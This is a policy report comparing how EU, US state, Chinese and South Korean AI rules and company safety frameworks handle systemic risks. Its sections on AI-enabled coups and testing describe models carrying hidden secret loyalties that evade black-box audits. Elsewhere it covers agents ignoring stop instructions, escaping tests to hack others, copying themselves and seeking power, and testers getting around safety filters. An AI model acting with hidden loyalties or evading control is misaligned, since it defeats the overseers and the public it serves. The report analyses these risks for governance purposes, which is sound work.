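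*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise test to decide which rules deal with systemic risk. It includes market concentration only if it is driven by general-purpose AI and could impair all or part of a sector, with serious consequences for the economy. To count, a rule must also direct someone to assess the risk or keep it under review. The test has no legal force, but a provider could use it to structure its own analysis.

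Under that test, the assessor can be a public authority. This makes sense for market dominance, because a provider usually can't see its competitors' contracts, but competition authorities can demand that information. However, EU competition law prohibits abusing a dominant position, not holding one, and it doesn't generally require an AI developer to predict how its dominance could affect society. Under the Code, other EU laws complement the safety chapter, so competition law doesn't justify skipping the subject in the open search.

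New York and Illinois will collect information about who owns AI developers, but neither state requires anyone to assess what those owners could do with the developers' models. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must file a statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company if it is privately held, or at least 50% if it is publicly traded. Illinois uses the same percentages.

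### Seizing political power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a small group take over a country. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to run the ministries, and they can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. If one refusal is enough to stop a plot, and people decide independently, then:

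chance that nobody refuses = (1 − p)^n

where p is each person's chance of refusing and n is the number of people the plot needs. With 2,000 people and a 1% chance of refusal each, the plot has about two chances in a billion of going ahead. If AI does all but 20 of the jobs, the chance rises to about 82%. Real people influence one another, and most plots can survive a few refusals, so the figures are only illustrative. But they show how much protection a country can lose even if the remaining people are no more willing to obey than before.

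Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- The head of a government or company replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that person.
- Someone builds a secret loyalty into a model, and the army or the civil service adopts it without knowing.
- A small group gets exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

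The argument assumes that AI will become good enough to replace soldiers and officials, and that governments will let it. Neither assumption is certain. A government could, for example, keep people in every role that involves the use of force.

The Code's fixed list covers some of the tools that someone plotting to seize power might use. Its cyber offence category includes an attack on the telephone network, and its harmful manipulation category includes propaganda aimed at millions of people. Neither category covers AI systems working as staff that carry out orders human officials would have refused, which is the central point of the argument.

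A signatory that considers such a takeover in its open search would have good reason to treat it as a systemic risk. Weaker models can't run a ministry, so the risk is plausibly specific to high-impact capabilities. An unlawful takeover of an EU country would also disrupt the Union market. It would closely fit two of the Code's contributing characteristics, because a few people could cause disproportionate harm and the damage would be hard to reverse.

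The value chain requirement is the main obstacle, and it affects the three scenarios differently. A secret loyalty could be present in every product built on the model, which would easily meet the requirement. If a group keeps a powerful model to itself, nothing spreads to other companies, so the provider could argue that the risk isn't systemic, even though exclusive access is what makes the group dangerous.

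The state laws cover even less. Their definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a bloodless takeover, even a permanent one. It may not cover a violent takeover either, because the clause on murder and cyberattacks applies only when no human meaningfully supervises the model, and people plotting a takeover would probably supervise theirs.

A secret loyalty fits the definition better. If an army's AI-controlled drones obey the developer's chief executive instead of their commanders and kill 80 people, the model has arguably evaded the control of its "user". A large developer that can foresee such an attack should therefore consider it under its safety framework.

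### What a developer could test

A developer could ask its model to help with clearly unlawful takeovers and record how often it complies. The test should include versions of the model without safeguards, since insiders are most likely to use those. It should also include long tasks, because a plot split into 300 small requests may look like ordinary office work.

Secret loyalties are harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits mostly missed a narrow secret loyalty, while checking the training data helped. The Code already mentions reviewing training data for signs of tampering as one way to gather information about a systemic risk.

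Other checks concern the company more than the model. The company's staff could count the people who can use the unrestricted version and find out whether any of them can change the model's training or delete its activity records without a colleague's approval. Testing the model would not reveal that one executive can do all of this alone.

### Institutions and self-assessment

One objection to requiring developers to assess concentration of power is that the risk depends more on a country's institutions than on the model. The same model is less dangerous where courts are independent and officers refuse unlawful orders. Developers have no special knowledge of these institutions, and few people would want an AI company to judge those of their own country.

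This is a good reason not to expect a developer to estimate the overall probability of a coup, but a weaker reason to assess nothing. The danger from biological weapons also depends on things outside the model, such as hospitals and police, and the Code lists the vulnerability of the "social environment" as a possible source of systemic risk. A developer can still measure how much of the work of a coup its model could take over from people who might refuse to do it.

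Self-assessment is a more serious problem because, in some of these scenarios, the person seizing power runs the company or controls its models. The staff assessing the risk might then answer to the person who poses it. The Code partly addresses this danger by including senior management in its definition of insider threats. But security rules work best against people who exceed their authority, and a chief executive may have the authority to order the change.

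The Code defines independent evaluators as people with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Such evaluators could help, but the Code generally requires their tests only for risks the company has already identified as systemic. Voluntary policies have a similar limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports, but Anthropic itself chose the "small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" in the first report under version 3.

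Illinois offers some protection against a company's own leaders. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The process covers dangers from catastrophic risks and violations of the act. An engineer who discovered plans for a bloodless takeover might therefore have to rely on other whistleblower laws, unless the company had also violated this act, for example by publishing false statements about its framework.

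### The exclusion for the federal government

All three state laws exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US Air Force lawfully uses a frontier model to plan an airstrike that kills 90 people, the developer doesn't have to treat that as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion may exist partly because the Constitution limits how far states can interfere with federal operations.

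The exclusion covers only the federal government, so it does not apply to a governor, a city police force or a foreign army. It also covers only the government's activity. If a model evades its military operators' control and kills people they never meant to attack, the harm arguably comes from the model's evasion rather than from anything the government lawfully did.

The exclusion covers only lawful activity, so it doesn't protect an illegal seizure of power. But a developer has to assess risks in advance, and courts may rule on legality only much later. Suppose a president declares an emergency and sends AI-controlled weapons to a protest, where they choose their own targets and kill 70 people. Fourteen months later, a court finds the order unlawful. The developer could argue that the order had seemed valid, but the state would have the better argument, because the exclusion requires activity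 to be lawful, not just to appear lawful. Even so, a developer could leave such cases out of its assessment by assuming that the government will obey the law.

Gradual changes are a bigger problem. A president whose party controls Congress might obtain new emergency powers one statute at a time. Each new power that the courts uphold makes more federal activity lawful, so the exclusion covers more as power becomes more concentrated.

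A federal agency that trained its own frontier model would seem to have no duties under the New York and Illinois laws. In both states, only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and the definition of "person" refers to nongovernmental organisations. California's law is less clear on this point because the definitions in AGORA's copy of the statute don't include "person".

The EU AI Act instead excludes AI systems that companies place on the market exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Schwab and colleagues note. If a defence ministry's targeting software uses a general-purpose model that the public also uses, the software can be outside the Act, but the provider must still assess the model. The American exclusion also covers lawful use outside defence, such as by the tax authorities or the immigration service.

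### Bills in Congress

WLRN's September 2026 overview, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, describes only one federal proposal that mentions overthrowing a government. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence". Their summary defines the term partly as AI capable enough to dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

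The proposal would impose a ban rather than require developers to assess risks, though someone would still have to determine whether a system had that capability. The definition depends on what a system could do, so it might cover one that would overthrow a government only on a person's orders. It probably wouldn't cover a less capable model that replaced 500 officials while people did the rest.

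Other bills could affect the balance of power without mentioning it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to shut down their systems, which could help against a model that seeks power for itself. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A secretary who abused that power could stop a political opponent's company and leave an ally's alone. Adding concentration of power to the bill's list of catastrophic risks without defining it carefully would make such abuse easier, because the secretary could accuse almost any successful AI company of having too much power.

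## Which risks do China, South Korea and other Asian countries name?

China's binding AI rules list content that public AI services must not produce, such as incitement to overthrow the state, but they don't name biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A voluntary Chinese framework discusses weapons and loss of control. South Korea requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks to life, safety and fundamental rights, but doesn't list particular disasters. In January 2026, its government said that no existing model met the criteria for this requirement. Japan's and Vietnam's AI laws contain no comparable duty for the most advanced models.

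### China's rules for public services

China still has no national law devoted to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. Its main binding rules for chatbots and image generators are the interim measures on generative AI, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023 and took effect that August. AGORA provides an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

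Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". They must not produce content that other laws prohibit, including content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. Providers must also take effective measures against discrimination, respect intellectual property, and avoid endangering people's health or infringing their privacy.

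The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally has no duties under them, whereas California requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that only publishes a model's weights may also be exempt, because it doesn't run a generative service. A firm that builds a public chatbot on those weights is the provider and has to comply.

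Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Because this criterion is about influence on the public, it could cover almost any popular chatbot. A specialised model that designs toxins for 50 laboratories might be far more dangerous and still not need an assessment under this article.

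### The 31 risks in the national standard

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these general rules into tests. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The full translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), comes from a research centre at Georgetown University. An appendix to the standard sets out 31 risks in five classes:

| Class | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
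| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected works, revealing trade secrets, monopolistic conduct |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, loss of privacy, defamation |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

None of the 31 mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Some dangerous answers would still fall under the list. Instructions for making a nerve agent might endanger national security, and the first class also includes "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". A provider could include weapons questions in its tests, but the standard contains no specific instruction to do so.

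Loss of control is much harder to fit into the list, because the list mostly describes the content of a model's output. An AI agent could ignore an instruction to stop and delete a hospital's patient records without writing anything the list forbids.

The standard is formally voluntary. *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a catalogue entry, classes it as a recommended national standard. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration, so a company that has to file a chatbot has a strong reason to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft it. However, CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

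### What a model must score

The standard's main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of all 31 risks. An appendix describes how to test this and how to check what the model refuses to answer:

1. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every risk, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two classes and at least 20 for each of the others.
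2. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions at random. At least 90% of the answers must be clean.
3. They ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. They ask at least 300 questions that the model should answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of them.

The last test covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sensitive. Neither the EU Code nor the US state laws limit refusals in this way.

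These requirements are demanding for ordinary content, where each bad answer does a little harm. They work poorly for rare and extreme dangers, because they judge a model on its average when a single answer could contribute to thousands of deaths. Suppose 12 of the 1,000 questions ask for help with weapons. A model that gives dangerous answers to all 12 and safe answers to the other 988 scores 98.8% and passes. The refusal test is stricter, but a model can still pass after answering 15 of the 300 forbidden questions, and all 15 could be about explosives.

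The tests also don't measure uplift, only whether an answer contains forbidden content.

In the earlier example of a model that scores CVs with foreign-sounding names slightly lower, the bias appears only when somebody compares many answers. Article 4 of the 2023 measures still requires the provider to prevent discrimination, but the standard's main test could easily miss this kind.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

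China's most detailed official discussion of extreme risks is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre published it on 15 September 2025. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The official announcement calls it a "technical document", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that the framework creates no binding duties.

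The framework covers nearly 30 risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the framework divides them into three classes: flaws in the technology itself, dangers from its use, and wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses. The framework also sets five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. Sheehan and Singer find this grading system rather abstract. TC260 has since invited organisations to help develop it into a formal standard.

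The framework describes "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here, "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge spreads, for instance to terrorists, not that a model escapes human control. The list resembles the CBRN category in the EU Code, but includes missiles instead of radiological weapons.

One proposed remedy is to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of a model's training data. This goes further than the national standard, which requires providers to filter out illegal and "unhealthy" content. A university toxicology textbook is neither, so providers following the standard would probably not filter it out.

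Removing weapons information from training data would only partly solve the problem the framework describes. The framework mentions that extremists could also get weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering. Even if a paper was not in the training data, a model could still find it online and explain it to a beginner.

The framework treats loss of human control as a separate danger. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that this includes the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. An appendix on trustworthy AI recommends that humans keep the final say at critical stages. The suggested safeguards include "circuit breakers" and a one-click control for extreme situations.

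These safeguards assume that somebody notices the problem in time, as OpenAI failed to do in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Chinese experts have no agreed definition of loss of control either. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found none in Chinese writing on AI. Based on the ordinary meaning of the Chinese word, it distinguishes two meanings, one in which a thing stops following rules or human wishes and another in which people lose the ability to manage it. The EU Code's definition is close to the second meaning, while California's, which requires a model to evade control, is closer to the first.

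The framework's importance depends on whether its ideas become binding rules. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards and regulation much faster than the United States does. TC260 published a draft plan for standards only four months after the first version of the framework, and some of the resulting standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have taken effect. But labelling fits China's long-standing concern with online content, and standards on weapons or loss of control would be a bigger departure. Sheehan and Singer say the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, and they don't expect that to change.

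### China's plans for new laws and standards

Chinese officials promised broader rules several times in 2026. In May, a vice minister of justice listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 16 October, a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for stronger assessment of AI risks.

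The most specific announcement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency. Caixin reports that China will speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and create safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI's whole life cycle. SBS News' *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* reports that Wang also said developers and operators should manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* adds that companies would get transition periods and that the government would review the rules regularly.

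Standards for the whole life cycle could close an important gap by applying during development, before a company offers any service to the public. But the reports of the briefing don't mention a date, a list of risks or a threshold for which models the new law would cover.

New proposals still rely on forbidden content. In late November, China's National Data Administration asked for comments on draft data rules, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). The rules would require AI companies to take reasonable steps not to generate content that endangers national security or conflicts with mainstream values. Companies that take these steps could face less liability, or none.

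China's export policy deals more directly with cyberattacks. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* reports that in October the commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models and agents. A spokesperson said people could use them to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. The restrictions would limit who can obtain the technology but wouldn't require its developers to test what it can do. They also exclude technology already made public in open-source releases or academic papers.

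### South Korea's duty for high-performance AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which sets safety duties for the most advanced models, has applied since 22 January 2026. The EU and California already had such duties in force. Officials nevertheless called South Korea's duties a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

South Korea's act has separate rules for "high-impact" and "high-performance" AI. High-impact AI means systems used in sensitive fields such as healthcare, hiring and energy, much like the EU's high-risk systems. High-performance AI means the most advanced models, and Article 32 covers their safety. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both sets of rules.

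Andrew Eichen, in a 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP, sets out three conditions for high-performance AI. A model must meet all of them:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It represents the state of the art.
- It could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

(Eichen gives the first figure as operations "per second", but the threshold is for the total used in training.)

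The developer of such a model must run a risk management programme throughout the model's life. Under the government's guidelines, the developer must look for systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and possible misuse. It must then analyse how severe and likely the risks are, reduce them, and reassess them to check that the measures worked. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams must carry out the assessment.

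This list names kinds of problem rather than kinds of disaster. Biological weapons aren't on it, but a developer would still have to consider them because they are an obvious form of misuse that threatens life. Bias is on the list, so a Korean developer can't leave discrimination out of its search on the ground that older models are just as biased. The duty is also wider than California's, since it covers risks to fundamental rights and sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage.

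The list in the Korean guidelines gives developers little help in setting priorities. A developer that spent 2% of its safety budget on weapons and 60% on factual errors could argue that it had covered the list, and so could one that did the reverse. The EU Code avoids this problem for its four specified risks. The Korean guidelines are also not legally binding, although they are the best indication of how the ministry will interpret the act.

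Loss of control appears in the guidelines only as an example of a safety incident, alongside leaks of personal information and harmful output. Developers must report safety incidents to the Ministry of Science and ICT within 24 hours of learning about them. An incident counts only if it has a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety.

### No models covered and no fines yet

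The duty may not have applied to anyone when it began. Kim Kyeong-man, a senior ministry official, said in January that no AI model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). Kim described the duty as a precaution for future models. The duty covers only models that meet all three conditions, so a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations can still be exempt if the ministry thinks it couldn't affect people widely enough.

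That judgement would be harder to defend at the end of 2026, after GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in AISI's hardest cyber range. If that model was trained with enough compute, it would be hard to argue that it could not significantly affect people's safety.

Enforcement is also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), and a company is fined only if it ignores an order to correct a violation. The government also promised a grace period until at least January 2027. During that time it will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026). The duties already apply, however, and Eichen notes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders.

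Some legislators want a more targeted rule. On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won and nine other members of the National Assembly introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that seriously threaten national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). This power would resemble the European Commission's power to designate models, but the Korean bill focuses on security.

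### Japan and Vietnam

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mainly encourages AI research and use. Its basic principles state that improper use could assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright. Companies must cooperate with the government's AI policies, but the act doesn't require developers to assess their models and contains no penalties. If AI harms people's rights, the government can study the case and give companies guidance.

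Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it has applied since March 2026. The law is closer to the EU's rules for AI systems than to the EU's rules for models. Providers classify each system as high, medium or low risk, partly by the harm it could do to life, health, people's rights or national security. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A company that builds a medical product on a general-purpose model therefore has more to assess than one that only supplies the model.

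### Three cases under the Chinese and Korean rules

| Case | China's 2023 measures and standard | China's Framework 2.0 (not binding) | South Korea, if the model meets all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot gives expert help with a nerve agent | Answer probably forbidden, but no specific test | Named risk | Covered as misuse |
| An unreleased model escapes a test and hacks another company | Not covered | Named risk | Unclear |
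| A public chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a regional dialect | Discrimination forbidden, but the test may miss it | Bias is a named concern | Covered as bias |

In the nerve agent case, once the Chinese provider discovers such answers, it must stop the model from giving them, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the problem to the authorities. The Korean developer must look for the danger in advance, and for a risk this severe, that difference matters more than whether the rules name the weapon.

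The Chinese measures don't cover the escaped model because no public service is involved, although China's ordinary laws against hacking may still apply. South Korea defines a developer as a company that "develops and provides" AI, so a company could argue that the law doesn't cover a model nobody has provided to customers. Even if the law does cover the model, an intrusion that exposes a few datasets may not have a significant enough impact to count as a safety incident.

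The dialect case shows the difference between the two countries' binding rules most clearly. Each of the chatbot's answers could pass the Chinese content test, because a poor answer isn't a discriminatory statement. A Korean developer that tested for bias would have to compare answers across groups of users, and could then find that some groups get worse answers.

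## What counts as assessing a risk, and what do developers assess in practice?

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company assesses a risk by writing scenarios, gathering information, testing the model, estimating the probability and severity of the harm, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish and follow their own methods but don't prescribe any tests. Neither the Code nor the state laws set an acceptable level of risk. Companies' public frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks in some detail, but most have little on harmful manipulation.

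### Scenarios and background research

Suppose a signatory of the Code is about to release a model that is good at writing software. Cyber offence is one of the four specified risks, so the company has to analyse it.

Under the Code by Samwald and colleagues, the company bases its analysis on scenarios. It might write one in which a gang with little technical skill uses the public version of the model to lock the computers of 40 hospitals and demand a ransom. In another, a foreign intelligence service steals the model's weights, removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack a power grid.

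Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios but sets no minimum number or level of detail. Testers must later match the skills of the attackers in the scenarios, so a company whose scenarios include only unskilled criminals could test its model less thoroughly.

The company also gathers information that doesn't come from the model. The Code suggests eight methods, including literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. None is compulsory, but the search must be broad and deep enough for the risk. For the hospital scenario, the company could find out how often gangs attack hospitals and at which step most attacks fail.

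### Testing the model

Measure 3.2 requires tests that are at least state of the art. Developers must also do open-ended testing, which can reveal abilities that nobody thought to look for. Appendix 3 adds more specific requirements for the full assessment before release.

The most important of these concerns elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show what it can do. Suppose the model breaks into 3 of 20 test networks when it gets one short instruction and no tools, but 14 when it gets software that a competent hacker could build in a week. If the scenarios include competent hackers, the company can't rely on the lower figure, because its testers must at least match the elicitation skills of likely misusers. They must also test the model with the kinds of tools it will have in planned products.

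The tests have to be scientifically sound, so others should be able to reproduce the results, which should also hold outside the test. If the company's decision depends on a filter that blocks hacking requests, testers must also try to get around the filter.

Appendix 3.4 deals with staff and resources:

- Test teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the subject. A relevant PhD or three years' work in the field is an indication of this.
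- They need suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.
- They need enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them.
- They need enough time to design, run and analyse the tests. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

The 20 days are an example and not a fixed minimum, but a company that allowed only six would need a good explanation.

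The company must also have qualified outsiders test the model, unless the model is similar to one the company has already assessed or the company can't find suitable evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company can go ahead without outside tests but must treat their absence as an additional source of uncertainty.

After release, the company must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

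### From test scores to an estimate

A test score doesn't show how much harm a model could cause. The company therefore has to model how the events in each scenario could lead to harm, and then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. For the hospital scenario, it could use a simple formula:

expected yearly harm = attempted attacks × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose gangs attempt 200 such attacks a year, and each success costs €20 million. Without the model, 1% succeed, so two attacks cause €40 million in damage. With the model, 3% succeed, so six attacks cause €120 million, an increase of €80 million a year. If the true success rate with the model is 6%, the increase is €200 million, so a small error in the tests can greatly change the estimate of added damage.

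The Code also accepts much less precise estimates, such as a score of "moderate" or a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact". It would let one company report "€80 million a year" and another with the same evidence report "moderate", which makes their assessments hard to compare.

### Risk tiers and the decision to release

The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, Measure 4.1 requires it to define risk tiers, levels of risk at which stated safeguards become necessary. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, but can also reflect other factors. For other systemic risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

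OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) introduced on 28 May, has three tiers for cyber offence:

1. The model gives help equivalent to public sources, or material help with known methods of attack.
2. It removes obstacles that stop small groups from carrying out more attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.
3. It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

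At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the company still has a threshold at which further safeguards become necessary. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in AISI's hardest cyber range looks close to the level of OpenAI's third tier. If OpenAI concludes that a model has reached that tier, it will need to define a fourth.

Companies must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the signatories' task force has discussed combining companies' forecasts into an industry-wide view.

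Reaching a tier doesn't automatically prevent a release. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk. It must also include a safety margin in case tests missed something, the model's abilities improve later or safeguards fail. OpenAI, for instance, has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to give a warning before a model reaches a critical level.

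If the risk isn't acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to make it acceptable before proceeding. The company may have to withhold the model, restrict access or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. In the hospital example, a better filter might cut successful attacks from six a year to three. The model would then add €20 million in expected damage instead of €80 million.

Under the Code, the company decides whether €20 million is acceptable, but it has to give the AI Office a detailed justification and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

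### Relief for similar models

The Code waives outside tests for a particular risk if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk, so a company that releases frequent small updates doesn't need outside tests every time. The Code also waives the duty to give evaluators access after release.

The company must meet the conditions on benchmark scores and reference models described earlier. It must also be unable to foresee any materially different scenario for the new model and know of no change that would materially increase the risk.

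Suppose an updated model scores no higher on hacking benchmarks but can now work unattended for four days. Long unattended attacks could be a new scenario, so the model probably wouldn't qualify for cyber offence. It might still qualify for CBRN risk, because the Code applies the test to each risk separately.

A reference model can lose its status, for example if somebody discovers a dangerous ability in it. The company then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during that time unless the company no longer considers its risks acceptable.

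### What the state laws leave to developers

California requires a large developer to describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it chooses safeguards and how it uses outside assessors. The statute has no counterpart to Appendix 3, so it doesn't specify how long tests should take or how hard testers should try. A developer could arguably meet the last requirement by stating that it uses no outside assessors, although its report on a new model must disclose how far outside assessors were involved.

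A developer can therefore choose a very lenient threshold. xAI's August 2025 framework counted the risk of loss of control as acceptable if a model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* rejected this threshold as absurd. California's law, which wasn't in force at the time, doesn't prohibit such a threshold. Under the Code, xAI would have to justify how it keeps the risk acceptable.

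Developers can also change their standards. OpenAI used to say it wouldn't release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but it dropped that rule in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). California's law wouldn't stop OpenAI from making a similar change to its framework today, but the company would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so their legal duty is only as strict and specific as the framework. This gives companies a reason to promise little. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a framework for complying with the laws and a separate policy for their own practices, which may go further. Separating the two is clear, but it may also limit which promises a state can enforce.

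### Which risks the companies' frameworks cover

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, 11 other companies followed, and lawmakers later built on these frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the 12 companies, which include Microsoft and Amazon but not Mistral.

The table compares the 2026 frameworks of OpenAI, Google and xAI, version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework as Anthropic (2026) described it in July. The xAI framework is the version xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June.

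| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (EU: CBRN; US: expert-level help) | Three tiers, mainly for chemical and biological threats | Tiers | One critical level and one lower level | Chemical and biological only | Named, no tiers published |
| Cyberattacks (EU: cyber offence; US: only if unsupervised) | Three tiers | Tiers | One critical level | Two outcomes for hacking, one for large-scale scams | Named, no tiers published |
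| Other unsupervised crimes (US only) | Listed under loss of control | Not in the company's description | Not a separate category | Extortion, under cybersecurity | Not a separate category |
| Loss of control (US: evading control) | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | Tiers, together with sabotage | Covered under "misalignment" and AI research | Two outcomes | Named, no tiers published |
| Harmful manipulation (EU only) | Named, no tiers published | Tiers | One "exploratory" level | Not one of the three areas | Named, no tiers published |

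The Code's fixed list has probably influenced which risks companies name. All four companies in the table that have signed the Code's safety chapter name harmful manipulation as a risk. Meta, which hasn't signed, doesn't include it among its three main risk areas. Two signatories seem to have added it only recently. Anthropic didn't mention manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, and the framework that xAI (2025) published that month had only two categories, malicious use and loss of control.

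OpenAI uses a single document for both California and the EU, and applies the Code's four risks in it. This is consistent with a suggestion by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that the Code's safety chapter could shape expectations beyond Europe.

### Persuasion and manipulation at OpenAI

OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed a fourth area, persuasion, in April 2025.

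OpenAI returned to the subject a year later in its compliance framework, using the Code's term, "harmful manipulation". But it calls its approach "exploratory" and defines no risk tiers. It currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks but not for this one. It argues that monitoring after release often works better against influence operations than testing beforehand.

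The argument has some merit, because a test before release can't show how many people a campaign will reach. But the experiments described earlier measured how persuasive models are, and a provider could use such results in its estimate. The Code requires both evaluations and monitoring. It also requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks, and OpenAI's public framework doesn't meet that requirement for manipulation.

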